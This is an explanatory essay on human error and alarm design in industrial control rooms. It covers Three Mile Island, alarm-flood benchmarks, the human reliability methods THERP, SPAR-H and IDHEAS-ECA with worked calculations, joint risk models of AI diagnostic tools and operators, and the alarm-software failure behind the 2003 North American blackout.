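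Reviewing only the control room could miss some problems. Investigators never established why the two emergency feedwater valves were closed, and one possibility was that somebody had closed them by mistake from a control point elsewhere in the plant. In *Potential Human Factors Deficiencies in the Design of Local Control Stations*, Hartley, Levy and Fecht (1984) examined such control points and asked whether the NRC's control room guidelines were sufficient for them.

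The accident also encouraged work on human reliability analysis and on computers that could help operators diagnose problems. The final report of the NRC's TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force included a section on "disturbance analysis systems", which were meant to trace a burst of alarms back to its cause. Some AI tools are now designed for the same purpose.

### What an AI monitor would have received

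Nobody has rerun the accident with an AI monitoring tool, so the lesson for such tools is an inference. Suppose a model that diagnoses leaks has an input labelled "relief valve position" that is really the command signal. Thirteen seconds into the accident, that input would read "closed". The model would have the same false information as the crew, and might attribute the falling pressure to something else. An operator could easily take its diagnosis as independent confirmation that the valve had shut, although the model and the indicator light both depended on the same signal.

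Giving the model more inputs could help, because the pressure and the drain-pipe temperature were inconsistent with a closed valve. But a model trained on this plant's records would have learned, as Zewe had, that the pipe was normally hot. If the valve had always moved as commanded in those records, the model would also have had no example of the valve's position differing from the command. It might still have flagged 285°F as unusual, which is easier than working out why.

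Engineers can deal with part of this before training a model by tracing each input to its source to find out whether it comes from a sensor on the equipment or from the command sent to it. A position sensor can also fail, so the model needs other evidence to check it against, such as flow or temperature. An operator still has to notice the result. The lights for the emergency feedwater valves were correct, but the crew missed them for eight minutes.

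### How many alarms are too many

The best-known numerical limits on alarms came two decades later, from a different industry. In 1994 an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems.

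The guide's benchmarks are for a single operator. In normal running, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 are definitely excessive. Under the American standard ISA-18.2, an alarm flood similarly begins at about ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, which leaves about a minute to read, interpret and act on each alarm. Even if Frederick and Faust had shared the alarms at Three Mile Island equally, each would have had more than 50 within a few minutes.

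These figures are rules of thumb, and the easiest way to meet them is to remove or hide alarms, possibly including ones that operators need. A designer might have thought the sump alarm at 4:11 was unimportant during a turbine shutdown. In the 2003 North American blackout, one control room had too few alarms because its alarm system had stopped working, and the operators did not know. To decide which alarms to keep, engineers have to ask what operators should do in response to each one and how long they have to do it.

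## Digital nuclear control rooms: putting numbers on human error

Modern nuclear control rooms have computer screens in place of many of the lights, dials and handles that the crew at Three Mile Island used. An operator opens a display, clicks on a drawing of a valve, and may follow the procedure on another screen. The screens can show related readings side by side, which would have helped the crew in 1979. They also make new mistakes possible, such as opening the wrong display or misreading a symbol.

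Engineers choosing between two display designs can use human reliability analysis to estimate which one leads to more errors, since they can't wait for enough real accidents to compare them. American nuclear risk studies have included this kind of analysis since the 1970s.

### From a task to a number

Suppose a cooling pump stops, its backup fails to start automatically, and the crew must start the backup from a screen. The analyst first defines failure as the crew not starting the backup within twenty minutes of the first pump stopping. This limit comes from an engineering calculation of how long the equipment can go without cooling. Without a time limit, the analyst couldn't say whether a crew that took twenty-five minutes had failed.

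The analyst then breaks the task into steps. An operator has to notice the alarm, open the right display, see that the backup is not running, find the procedure, click "start" and check that water is flowing. Each step can go wrong in several ways. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common division between errors of omission, in which someone leaves out a required action, such as checking the flow, and errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong or unnecessary action, such as starting the wrong pump. Operators at Three Mile Island made an error of commission when they cut back the emergency cooling. Errors of commission are harder to list in advance because there are so many wrong things a person could do.

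The analyst next estimates how likely these errors are, using simulator sessions, plant records, published tables or, very often, expert judgement, and enters the result in the plant's risk model, which combines human errors with equipment failures. Suppose the first pump stops once in ten years and the automatic start fails one time in a hundred. All three failures will coincide about once in 100,000 years if the crew's error probability is 0.01, but about once in 2,000 years if it is 0.5. The plant probably has decent records for the pump and the automatic start, so the crew's error probability is likely to be the least certain of the three figures.

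### THERP, SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA

The oldest of the three main American methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. It provides tables of error probabilities for single actions, such as pressing a button or reading a gauge. For diagnosis, it bases the probability of failure mainly on how much time has passed. On its standard curve, the chance that a crew has still not diagnosed an unusual event is 0.1 after ten minutes, 0.001 after thirty and 0.0001 after an hour. The crew at Three Mile Island took two hours and 22 minutes to close the block valve. The curve is for ordinary conditions, and analysts should adjust it for bad ones, but extra time does little to help a crew that is confident in the wrong explanation.

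SPAR-H is a quicker method that NRC analysts use, for example, to judge how serious an event at a plant was. It starts with a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, then adjusts each with multipliers for up to eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that "diagnosis" covers all the thinking involved, even just deciding to act, so analysts should nearly always include it. SPAR-H does not help analysts identify possible failures. Boring and Blackman traced most of its multipliers to THERP, so getting similar answers from the two methods does not independently confirm a result.

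*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the NRC's newer method in full. IDHEAS-ECA divides the work into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams, and covers the ways each could fail. It separately calculates the chance that the crew does everything right but too late. The time a crew needs follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve stretched to the right, usually with a spread parameter of 0.28. If half of all crews would finish within ten minutes, about 7 per cent will run out of time when fifteen minutes are available, and fewer than 1 per cent when twenty are.

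The methods also combine bad conditions differently. In SPAR-H, three conditions that would separately multiply an error probability by 2, 5 and 10 multiply it by 100 when they occur together. IDHEAS-ECA has its own factors and weights, but for most of them it adds the increases, so the same three numbers would give a multiplier of 1 + 1 + 4 + 9, or 15. It isn't obvious which method is closer to the truth. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for the form of the IDHEAS-ECA calculation.

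| | THERP | SPAR-H | IDHEAS-ECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the analyst rates | Single actions | A whole failure, split into diagnosis and action | Critical tasks, by mental function |
| Starting numbers | Handbook tables and a time curve | 0.01 and 0.001 | Base rates for each way of failing |
| Several bad conditions | Adjustments to the table values | Multiplied | Mostly added |
| Dependence between errors | Assumed, unless the analyst can justify leaving it out | Left out, unless the analyst can justify it | Worked out from how the first error changes the situation |

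### A worked SPAR-H estimate

In the pump example, suppose the crew faces unexpected alarms and a threat to the plant, which SPAR-H rates as high stress. Several things have gone wrong at once and the signs are ambiguous, so the task is highly complex. The interface is poor because the operator cannot see the pump's flow from the screen with the start button. The 2005 SPAR-H manual gives these conditions multipliers of 2, 5 and 10. Multiplying the base rate of 0.01 by all three gives 1.0, which would mean every crew fails.

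That is too pessimistic, and one more bad condition would push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The manual therefore requires a correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable:

HEP = N·P / (N(P − 1) + 1)

HEP is the human error probability, N is the base rate and P is the product of the multipliers. With N = 0.01 and P = 100, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 0.01 × 99 + 1 = 1.99, so the HEP is about 0.50.

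The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. A base rate of 0.01 means one failure for every 99 successes. Multiplying those odds by 100 gives 100 failures for every 99 successes, a failure probability of slightly more than half. The probability stays below 1 however large the odds become.

The action itself adds very little. If clicking "start" has the base error probability of 0.001, the combined figure is still about 0.50.

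Because of the correction, adding high stress to the other two conditions seems to make almost no difference. If the analyst leaves stress out, there are only two unfavourable conditions, so the correction no longer applies and simple multiplication gives 0.01 × 50 = 0.50. Applying the correction in both cases would remove the anomaly, since the two conditions would then give 0.34.

Leaving stress out might well be right. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one problem twice, and note that stress often results from too little time, complexity or poor procedures. If the poor display makes the task complex and the crew anxious, the analyst should count only the display, and the estimate falls to 0.1. But if the display gives false information rather than just being awkward, its multiplier rises from 10 to 50, and with the other two conditions the estimate is 0.83. Careful analysts could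 defend any of these figures for the same control room, depending on what they thought the main difficulty was. Whaley and colleagues expect most estimates for crews responding to an accident to lie between 0.1 and 0.0001, so an estimate of 0.50 should at least make the analyst check for double counting.

SPAR-H allows analysts to lower their estimate of human error when operators have symptom-based procedures, which American plants have had since the early 1980s. Whaley and colleagues say analysts should do this only when there is clear evidence that the procedure would quickly help with an otherwise difficult diagnosis.

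### What a second operator adds

A second operator who checks the first helps less if the same screen can mislead them both. THERP defines five levels of dependence between operators, each with a formula for the probability that the second fails once the first has failed. In these formulas, N is the probability that an operator working independently would fail, here 0.01 for both.

| Dependence | Formula | Second operator fails, given that the first has | Both fail |
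|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even at low dependence between the two operators, the probability that both err is about six times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying 0.01 by 0.01. At high dependence, the second operator's check only halves the probability of error.

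Each formula in effect assumes that the second operator sometimes just repeats the first one's error and otherwise judges independently. The second operator repeats the error one time in 20 under low dependence, one time in seven under moderate dependence, and half the time under high dependence. Making the second operator more skilled therefore achieves very little. If training cut that person's own error probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the probability that they also err after the first operator's error would only fall from 0.151 to 0.144 under moderate dependence. Giving the second operator a different source of information, such as a flow meter that does not share a sensor with the main display, is usually better.

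Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for these proportions and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts still use the original equations.

Choosing the level also takes judgement. In SPAR-H, the analyst considers whether the same crew is acting, how close together the actions are in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new information arrives in between. Whaley and colleagues argue that a shared misunderstanding of the situation links two failures. A missed alarm on Monday and a valve error on Thursday are probably unrelated, even if the same person made both mistakes. Two errors made ten minutes apart by a crew that wrongly believes a valve is shut are closely related, and the link may last until somebody learns something that contradicts the belief. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor from the next shift may have broken such a link.

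SPAR-H also has a rule for checkers, which makes dependence at least moderate for the third error in a series and at least high for the fourth. Whaley and colleagues found that analysts were applying this rule to any third or fourth failure in an accident, and limit it to people who check an operator's work over their shoulder, particularly when the people involved know and trust each other and fill in no form.

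In the NRC's dependency model for IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation and which later tasks this affects, then recalculates the error probabilities for those tasks instead of using the five levels. For example, a crew that opens the wrong valve may then have less time and more alarms to deal with. This method is more realistic, but it takes more work and gives analysts more to disagree about.

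### Predictions and real crews

Real crews have failed as often as half the time on a simulator, so a human error probability of 0.50 is plausible for trained operators. The best-known test of human reliability analysis (HRA) methods is the International HRA Empirical Study, which used a research simulator at Halden in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with a simulated burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak from the first loop into the second. Without seeing the results, about a dozen teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task and what would cause the trouble.

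In the standard version, one of the 14 crews took too long to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator. In a harder version, another fault hid the usual signs of a burst tube, and seven of the 14 took too long.

A later task closely resembled the accident at Three Mile Island. After the crews used a relief valve to lower the pressure, the valve stayed partly open. Seven crews had an indicator that showed the valve as closed, and none of them shut the block valve in the few minutes allowed. The other seven had an indicator that showed the relief valve as open, and all of them shut the block valve in time. This is unusually clear evidence that the information on the display can matter more than differences between crews.

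The analysts were better at predicting which tasks would be difficult than at estimating how often crews would fail. Their estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and they tended to be too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Fourteen crews are far too few to tell an error probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001, so the study could closely test only the higher estimates.

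Most methods had been used by only one team each, so it was hard to tell whether differences in the results came from the methods or the analysts. A follow-up study on an American plant's training simulator therefore had more than one team use each method. Teams using the same method still produced different numbers, largely because they had different ideas of what the crew would find difficult, which a better formula cannot do much to change. The NRC had earlier compared the available methods with its own guide to good practice, but comparing documents could not show how differently two analysts would apply the same method.

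### Errors that begin on the screen

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have tried to rely less on judgement by recording what people do on digital displays. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *InSight-R*, gave six graduate students in nuclear engineering five sets of tasks on a simulator. The students mostly had to find a reading and check it, for example whether a pressure was 13.86 megapascals. Software recorded every click and cursor movement, and a reward for the fastest student encouraged them to hurry.

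The students made errors on 12 of the routes they took through the displays, and seven of these were among the slower routes. The researchers treat slow routes as a warning sign even where nobody has made an error yet. This seems reasonable, but seven out of 12 is weak support. All the errors were errors of commission. The students never left out a step, which Xiao and colleagues credit to the card on which they ticked off each one. The study had no comparison group working without cards, so it is hard to be sure.

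They also measured how crowded each display was, how many of its labels had similar names and how far the cursor had to travel. A small neural network used these measurements to predict which of three quality ratings each display should get. Its accuracy averaged 87.5 per cent over five rounds of testing and ranged from 62.5 to 100 per cent, apparently with only eight examples in each round. The network has about 11,000 adjustable weights, which is a lot for so little data. Its target ratings also came from expert judgement, which the method was supposed to replace.

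The other study, *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), used 59 official reports of real events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. In one event, an operator thought the symbol "O" on a valve meant closed when it meant open. In another, a newly assigned operator pressed the wrong button in a tightly packed group. Two analysts independently classified each report by whether someone had departed from a procedure or the procedure itself was deficient, and by whether the interface had contributed. They agreed in most cases and settled the rest by discussion.

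| | Procedure problem | No procedure problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface problem | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| No interface problem | 27 | 10 | 37 |

The odds of a procedure problem were 19 to 3 when the interface had contributed and 27 to 10 when it had not, an odds ratio of 2.35. Xiao and colleagues claim in the abstract that interface problems more than double the likelihood of a procedural deviation, but they acknowledge in the body of the paper that the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 9.68, so the data are compatible with a large increase, no effect or a reduction.

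Other figures in the paper need similar caution. The abstract puts interface problems at 42.6 per cent of all events, but that is the share among the less serious class of events. The share for all 59 events is 37.3 per cent. Another odds ratio, of about 16, compares events that had both kinds of problem with events that had only a procedure problem. All of these events involve a procedure problem by definition, so it is hard to see what this ratio measures. The researchers also trained a model to predict which events involved a procedure problem. It was right 68 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing "yes" would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

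Even much better statistics on these reports could not produce a human error probability, because calculating one requires the number of opportunities for error as well as the number of errors. Nobody writes a report when an operator reads a confusing symbol correctly, so operators might have misread the "O" once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand.

To check their findings, Xiao and colleagues had six graduate students make 518 checks on a simulator, in tasks that deliberately included confusing names, similar codes and scattered readings. The students made 22 errors (4.25 per cent), and the largest category, with six errors, was confusion between similar items. The researchers present this as evidence that the interface caused the errors, but nobody did the same tasks without these features, so it is impossible to say how many errors the features caused. The experiment closely resembles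 the one in *InSight-R*, with the same number of students and scenarios and some of the same display codes, so the two may not be independent.

The individual cases are more convincing than the statistics. If a procedure calls for an open valve and an operator can mistake the symbol for "open" as "closed", the operator may do the wrong thing while believing they are following the procedure. Removing the contradiction is worthwhile whatever the exact odds ratio. Xiao and colleagues propose treating such combinations of display and procedure problems as a separate performance shaping factor. SPAR-H multiplies the effects of two bad conditions, which already makes them worse together than the sum of their separate effects, but it cannot distinguish a poor display and a poor procedure that contradict each other from two that are merely poor.

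### AI failure and human error in one model

Most research that combines AI with human reliability analysis uses AI to study the operator. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues' review covers systems that detect errors as they happen or estimate an operator's mental state. But when a plant gives its operators an AI diagnostic tool, its risk model has to include the tool's errors, the crew's errors, and how one affects the other.

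A simple joint model needs three probabilities: *q*, the chance that the tool is wrong; *a*, the chance that the crew fails to correct it when it is wrong; and *b*, the chance that the crew reaches the wrong diagnosis even though the tool is right. The chance of ending up with a wrong diagnosis is then

q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose, for illustration, that the crew alone would misdiagnose 5 per cent of events. Suppose also that the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, that the crew fails to correct 60 per cent of the tool's errors, and that the crew goes wrong 1 per cent of the time when the tool is right. The crew using the tool would then misdiagnose 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.2 per cent of events, which is less than half the rate without it. An analyst who multiplied the tool's 2 per cent by the crew's original 5 per cent would get 0.1 per cent, which is about twenty times too low.

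The average can also hide poor results on unfamiliar faults, where the crew most needs help. If the tool is wrong about 30 per cent of these faults and the other figures stay the same, the crew will misdiagnose about 19 per cent of them. If the crew would have misdiagnosed only 10 per cent without the tool, using it makes their diagnoses worse.

Operator-error tables such as THERP's do not supply *a*, because they cover reading instruments and operating controls rather than deciding whether to believe an AI tool's diagnosis. Whether a crew believes the diagnosis probably depends on how often the tool has been right before, whether operators can see its evidence and how long checking takes. The value of *a* may also rise as the tool improves, because operators who rarely catch an error may stop looking for one.

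SPAR-H has no separate category for such an AI tool. Whaley and colleagues include software quality under the human-machine interface, which an analyst rates as good, nominal, poor or misleading. An AI tool might be good on most days and misleading on the day of the accident, and these ratings multiply the estimated probability of human error by 0.5 and 50 respectively. A single rating in between would describe neither situation, so it is better to put the tool's correct and incorrect outputs on separate branches of the risk model. A tool with many false alarms could also receive the worst interface rating even when it is correct, because SPAR-H gives that rating to any instrument so unreliable that operators ignore it.

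The risk model also has to account for bad data that reaches both the AI tool and the crew, like the valve signal at Three Mile Island. Analysts handle shared equipment by entering the same component wherever the model depends on it, so that one power failure disables two pumps in the calculation as it would in the plant. They can do the same with a sensor that feeds both an AI tool and a display.

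Joint models of this kind exist for other industries. H-SIA, a method that Ramos, Thieme, Utne and Mosleh published in 2020 for autonomous ships, sets out the tasks of the software and its human supervisor side by side and traces how a failure in one affects the other. Analysts could draw such a diagram for a control room now, but estimating the probabilities is much harder. A new version of the tool may change *q* immediately, and *a* will change more slowly as operators get used to the new version.

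### Is the number worth having?

Some critics object to the idea of a human error probability. Erik Hollnagel, who developed his own human reliability method in the 1990s, later argued that performance depends so heavily on the situation that it makes little sense to give an action its own error rate. Others accept the idea but distrust the inputs. The Tsinghua researchers complain that experts decide which failures to include and how bad the conditions are, and that other experts cannot easily reproduce these decisions. The studies with real crews support this complaint.

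Very small error probabilities are the least believable. An analyst can multiply several favourable conditions together and conclude that a crew will fail once in ten million attempts. Whaley and colleagues suggest a lower limit of 0.00001 for a single error, because below that, events the analyst never considered become more likely than the ones in the calculation. Their example is an operator aged 40 to 50 dying of a heart attack, which they put at about one in a million per hour. That rate looks too high, because it comes to over 8 per cent in ten years, more than QRISK2 gave a healthy man of 55 for any heart attack or stroke. Their point holds even if the rate is ten times too high, because a crew can fail in many other unlikely ways.

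Defenders reply that a plant's risk model has to contain some figure for crew error, because leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, which is certainly wrong. They can also point out that much of the benefit comes before the calculation, when an analyst works through the task step by step and finds, for instance, that the operator cannot see the flow from the screen with the start button.

Both sides have a point, but the estimates are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often accidents will happen. In the pump example, improving the display from poor to nominal reduces the SPAR-H estimate of error probability from 0.50 to 0.1. If the true base rate is 0.003 instead of 0.01, the estimates become 0.23 and 0.03. In both cases, the better display reduces the estimated error probability at least fivefold. This comparison still depends on the multiplier of 10 for a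 poor display, and the best way to check that multiplier is to have crews do the same task on both displays.

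## The 2003 North American blackout: control rooms without alarms

Analysts estimating human error in a control room usually start with an alarm and estimate how likely the crew is to miss or misread it. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarms in an Ohio control room stopped working, and the operators did not realise it for about an hour and a half. By a quarter past four, a blackout had cut off 61,800 megawatts (MW) of electricity demand in an area with about 50 million people across eight American states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The software involved was conventional and used no trained model.

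The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The blackout began on the grid of FirstEnergy, which supplied Cleveland and Akron. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring grid. Each company had a reliability coordinator, an organisation that watches over several companies' grids. FirstEnergy's was the Midwest ISO (MISO), and AEP's was PJM.

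Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid always be able to survive the loss of any one line or generator. After such a loss, operators have 30 minutes to make the grid ready for the next. At 15:05 that day, FirstEnergy's grid could have survived any one of more than 800 such failures. The investigators therefore ruled out the hot weather and the heavy flows of power across the region as direct causes.

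### From the first fault to the cascade

Cleveland and Akron depended on a few 345,000-volt lines from the south. If one trips (disconnects automatically), its power immediately shifts to the others. The added load heats them and makes the metal expand, so they sag closer to the ground.

| Time | The grid | The software | What FirstEnergy's operators believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit at Eastlake, on Lake Erie, shuts down | MISO's main analysis program is not running automatically | Voltages need support, as on other days of high demand |
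| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's main lines are all in service | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls | Nothing has changed |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, trips and reconnects | No alarm appears | When AEP calls about it at 14:32, they have seen nothing |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | No further line is lost | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | Nobody tells them |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Computer staff restart a server at 15:08, but the alarms stay frozen | They do not know the line is out |
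| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips | The alarms are still frozen | Something is wrong, probably on another company's grid |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips again and stays out | MISO's program produces a correct result | At 15:42, one operator tells computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines around Akron are failing | Computer staff prepare to restart both servers | The shift supervisor tells his manager they seem to be losing the system |
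| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins | MISO's programs have been fully back for two minutes | They know they are in trouble but have declared no emergency |

The first three lines failed because trees had grown tall enough to touch them. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load, Hanna–Juniper 88 per cent and Star–South Canton 93 per cent of its emergency rating, so none of them should have sagged dangerously. A tree-trimming crew working near Hanna–Juniper saw the contact. No alarm could have prevented the first fault, but with a working alarm system the operators would have known that they had 30 minutes to prepare for a second.

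### The fault in the alarm program

FirstEnergy's energy management system, the software that collects and displays readings from the grid, came from the company that became GE Energy. Engineers there took about eight weeks to find the fault in its alarm program. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that, according to GE Energy manager Mike Unum, a coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at the same time, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

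Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process runs first. Suppose each entry in a list of alarms gives the position of the next one. If two processes add entries at the same moment, entry 7 might point to entry 8 and entry 8 back to entry 7. A program reading the list would then go back and forth between them and never reach the later alarms.

The two processes had to collide within a few milliseconds, which made the fault very hard to reproduce. The engineers eventually did so by adding delays to the code while feeding alarms into it. Unum said the software had run for more than three million hours, or about 340 years for a single control room, without triggering the fault, and doubted that more testing would have found it. But most of those hours were presumably ordinary, and the fault appeared during an unusual combination of events and alarms. A long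 record of normal operation is weak evidence of how software will behave in unusual conditions.

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, told the Register that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build reliable software. He may be right about the industry, but FirstEnergy could have planned for a loss of alarms without foreseeing this particular fault. Its alarms had failed before, and one operator told investigators that he was not surprised when they failed again.

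GE (2004) objected to claims that its software had caused the blackout, and said that operators still had access to accurate information. The point about access is partly true, since FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid readings and sending them to MISO and AEP. But to find a lost line without alarms, an operator would have had to repeatedly check many separate screens, and would not have kept doing so all afternoon without knowing that the alarms were not working.

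### Why the backup failed too

FirstEnergy kept a spare server running, ready to take over if another one failed. When the main alarm server failed at 14:41, all its programs moved to the spare automatically. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and unprocessed data kept piling up. The spare failed 13 minutes later.

A spare computer protects against hardware failure but gives little protection against a software fault that moves with the program, which makes this a common-cause failure. With both servers down, operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, could take as long as 59 seconds. Pen charts on the control room wall also kept scrolling but drew flat lines at the last reading they had received, and there is no sign that any operator noticed.

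The failing servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main one at 15:08. The start-up checks showed every expected process running, so the staff thought they had fixed the problem and did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. When they learned at 15:42 that the alarms were not working, they discussed restarting the whole system. The operators decided against it because they would have had even less information during the restart, when the grid already looked precarious. A full restart early the next morning brought the alarms back.

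### MISO's state estimator

FirstEnergy's coordinator might have noticed what FirstEnergy missed, but one of the coordinator's main tools, its state estimator, was also not working. A state estimator is a program that calculates voltages and power flows throughout the grid by combining the available measurements with a mathematical model. The model is needed because meters are slightly inaccurate and do not cover the whole grid.

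In the usual method, the program looks for the set of flows that minimises

(measured value − calculated value)², added up over all meters

with more weight on the more accurate meters. Suppose 100 MW enters a substation according to one meter and leaves by two identical lines, whose meters read 53 and 50. These readings cannot all be right, because 53 and 50 make 103. If all three meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 101 MW in and 50.5 MW out on each line. No meter is then more than 2.5 MW out.

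Suppose the second line trips, but nobody updates the model. The meters read 100 MW in, 100 MW on the first line and 0 on the second. The model still divides the power equally, so its best fit is 50 MW on each line, and two of the three meter readings differ from it by 50 MW. The program reports a large mismatch or fails to find a solution. The meters are correct, and the error is in the model's list of lines in service.

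MISO's state estimator failed twice in one afternoon. At about 12:15, it gave a result with an unacceptable mismatch because the model included an Indiana line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the model and got a good result at 13:00. He then forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch.

Somebody noticed at about 14:40, but the program failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped at 14:02, and the model still showed it as in service. An engineer suspected this, but at 15:09 a MISO operator told him, wrongly, that the line was working. He spent another twenty minutes trying to make the model fit before MISO called PJM, which was responsible for that area, and learned that the line was out. The program produced a good result at 15:41.

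The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line had almost no electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, but it stopped MISO from running contingency analysis, which uses the state estimator's result to calculate what would happen if each important line or generator failed next. After Harding–Chamberlin tripped at 15:05, this analysis could have shown that losing Hanna–Juniper would overload a third line. Hanna–Juniper tripped 27 minutes later. FirstEnergy had its own state estimator and contingency analysis, but its operators did not consult them that afternoon.

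MISO's computers received data showing that circuit breakers (the switches at the ends of the line) on Harding–Chamberlin had opened, but its display did not show which line the breakers belonged to. An operator would have had to look them up by hand. MISO's staff did not discover that the line had tripped until they reviewed the breaker log that evening.

### What each control room knew

AEP had the best early evidence. It owned one end of the Star–South Canton line and saw the line trip and reconnect at 14:27. When AEP called five minutes later, FirstEnergy's operators said they had seen nothing at their end. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and FirstEnergy's operator answered that without an alarm he saw no problem. A minute later, AEP dismissed part of its evidence as a "fluke", although that evidence was correct.

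From 15:35, calls came in from power stations and other control centres. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes and said he knew something was wrong. A FirstEnergy operator thought the trouble must be on the local distribution network or be "somebody else's problem". The tree-trimming crew's report arrived at 15:45 but named the wrong line, Eastlake–Juniper. An operator checked that line and saw power flowing through it normally, which added to the confusion.

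At 15:56, PJM warned that FirstEnergy's Sammis–Star line was above its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm this. It was using a limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of the total load on a line), while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076. PJM would have treated a flow of 1,200, for example, as an emergency, while FirstEnergy would have considered it acceptable, even if both had perfect meters.

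FirstEnergy's operators also shared little with one another. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs. One log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the first such entry in another is at 15:45. The operator who wrote the 14:14 entry may have added it later. If he did know at 14:14, there is no sign that he told anyone.

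These failures make it hard to blame the software alone. Together, the callers had enough evidence to work out that FirstEnergy was losing lines, although none of them had all of it. Having several people check the same grid is a weak safeguard if each of them defers to the company that owns the lines, and that company is relying on alarms that have stopped working.

### How the cascade outran the operators

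Losing the three large lines pushed their power onto smaller ones, and from 15:39 these failed too. At 16:05:57, the Sammis–Star line tripped without touching a tree. Its protective relay, an automatic switch controller, divided the voltage by the current. A short circuit makes this ratio fall sharply because the voltage drops while the current surges. An overload on a weak grid can produce a similar reading. At 91 per cent of normal voltage and 120 per cent of the line's rated current, for example, the ratio is about a quarter lower than at normal voltage and rated current.

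Relays across the region then treated overloads as short circuits and disconnected more lines. By 16:13, the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants. Most of these losses came within about three minutes, after 16:09, too quickly for control rooms to coordinate by telephone.

The operators could have acted in the hour before the blackout. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 22 per cent of the area's total, before the Sammis–Star line tripped would have prevented it. Before 15:41, cutting between 500 and 1,000 MW would have been enough to keep that line in service.

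Working alarms would have given the operators time, but they might not have used it. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for cutting demand, and few of the switches needed to do so could be operated from the control room. The operators had never practised a major emergency on a simulator. Between 15:45 and 16:06, they knew something was seriously wrong but did not disconnect any customers.

### Reading silence as good news

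At Three Mile Island, alarms arrived too fast for the crew to use. FirstEnergy's operators instead saw no new alarms, which could have meant either that the grid was healthy or that the alarm program had stopped. An AI monitoring tool that reports only abnormal readings has the same weakness, since it may give no warning either when all is well or when it has lost its data.

A long silence is a sign that the alarm system may have failed, because some alarms arrive even on good days. If a control room averages one alarm every ten minutes and alarms arrive at random, the chance of none in 90 minutes is e⁻⁹, or about one in 8,000. Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this, but 90 minutes of silence on a busy summer afternoon should still have looked odd.

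A simple timer could raise a warning after a long gap between alarms, but the time limit would be difficult to set. At the same alarm rate, a 30-minute limit would give about seven false warnings a day. A one-hour limit would cut this to about one every three days, but on 14 August the warning would have come at 15:14, after the first line had tripped.

### Heartbeats, independent displays and procedures

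A heartbeat avoids this problem because it is a short signal that the alarm program sends every few seconds, regardless of what is happening on the grid. A separate device sounds a warning if the signal stops. The Task Force noted that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure and that FirstEnergy's was not.

A signal sent by the server would have started again after the 15:08 restart, even though the alarms were still frozen, because all the processes were running. A better check creates a harmless test alarm every minute and confirms that it reaches the operators' screen. This would have revealed the fault within a minute or two of 14:14, about fifty minutes before Harding–Chamberlin tripped. The check should also run on a separate computer, so that one fault cannot stop both it and the alarms.

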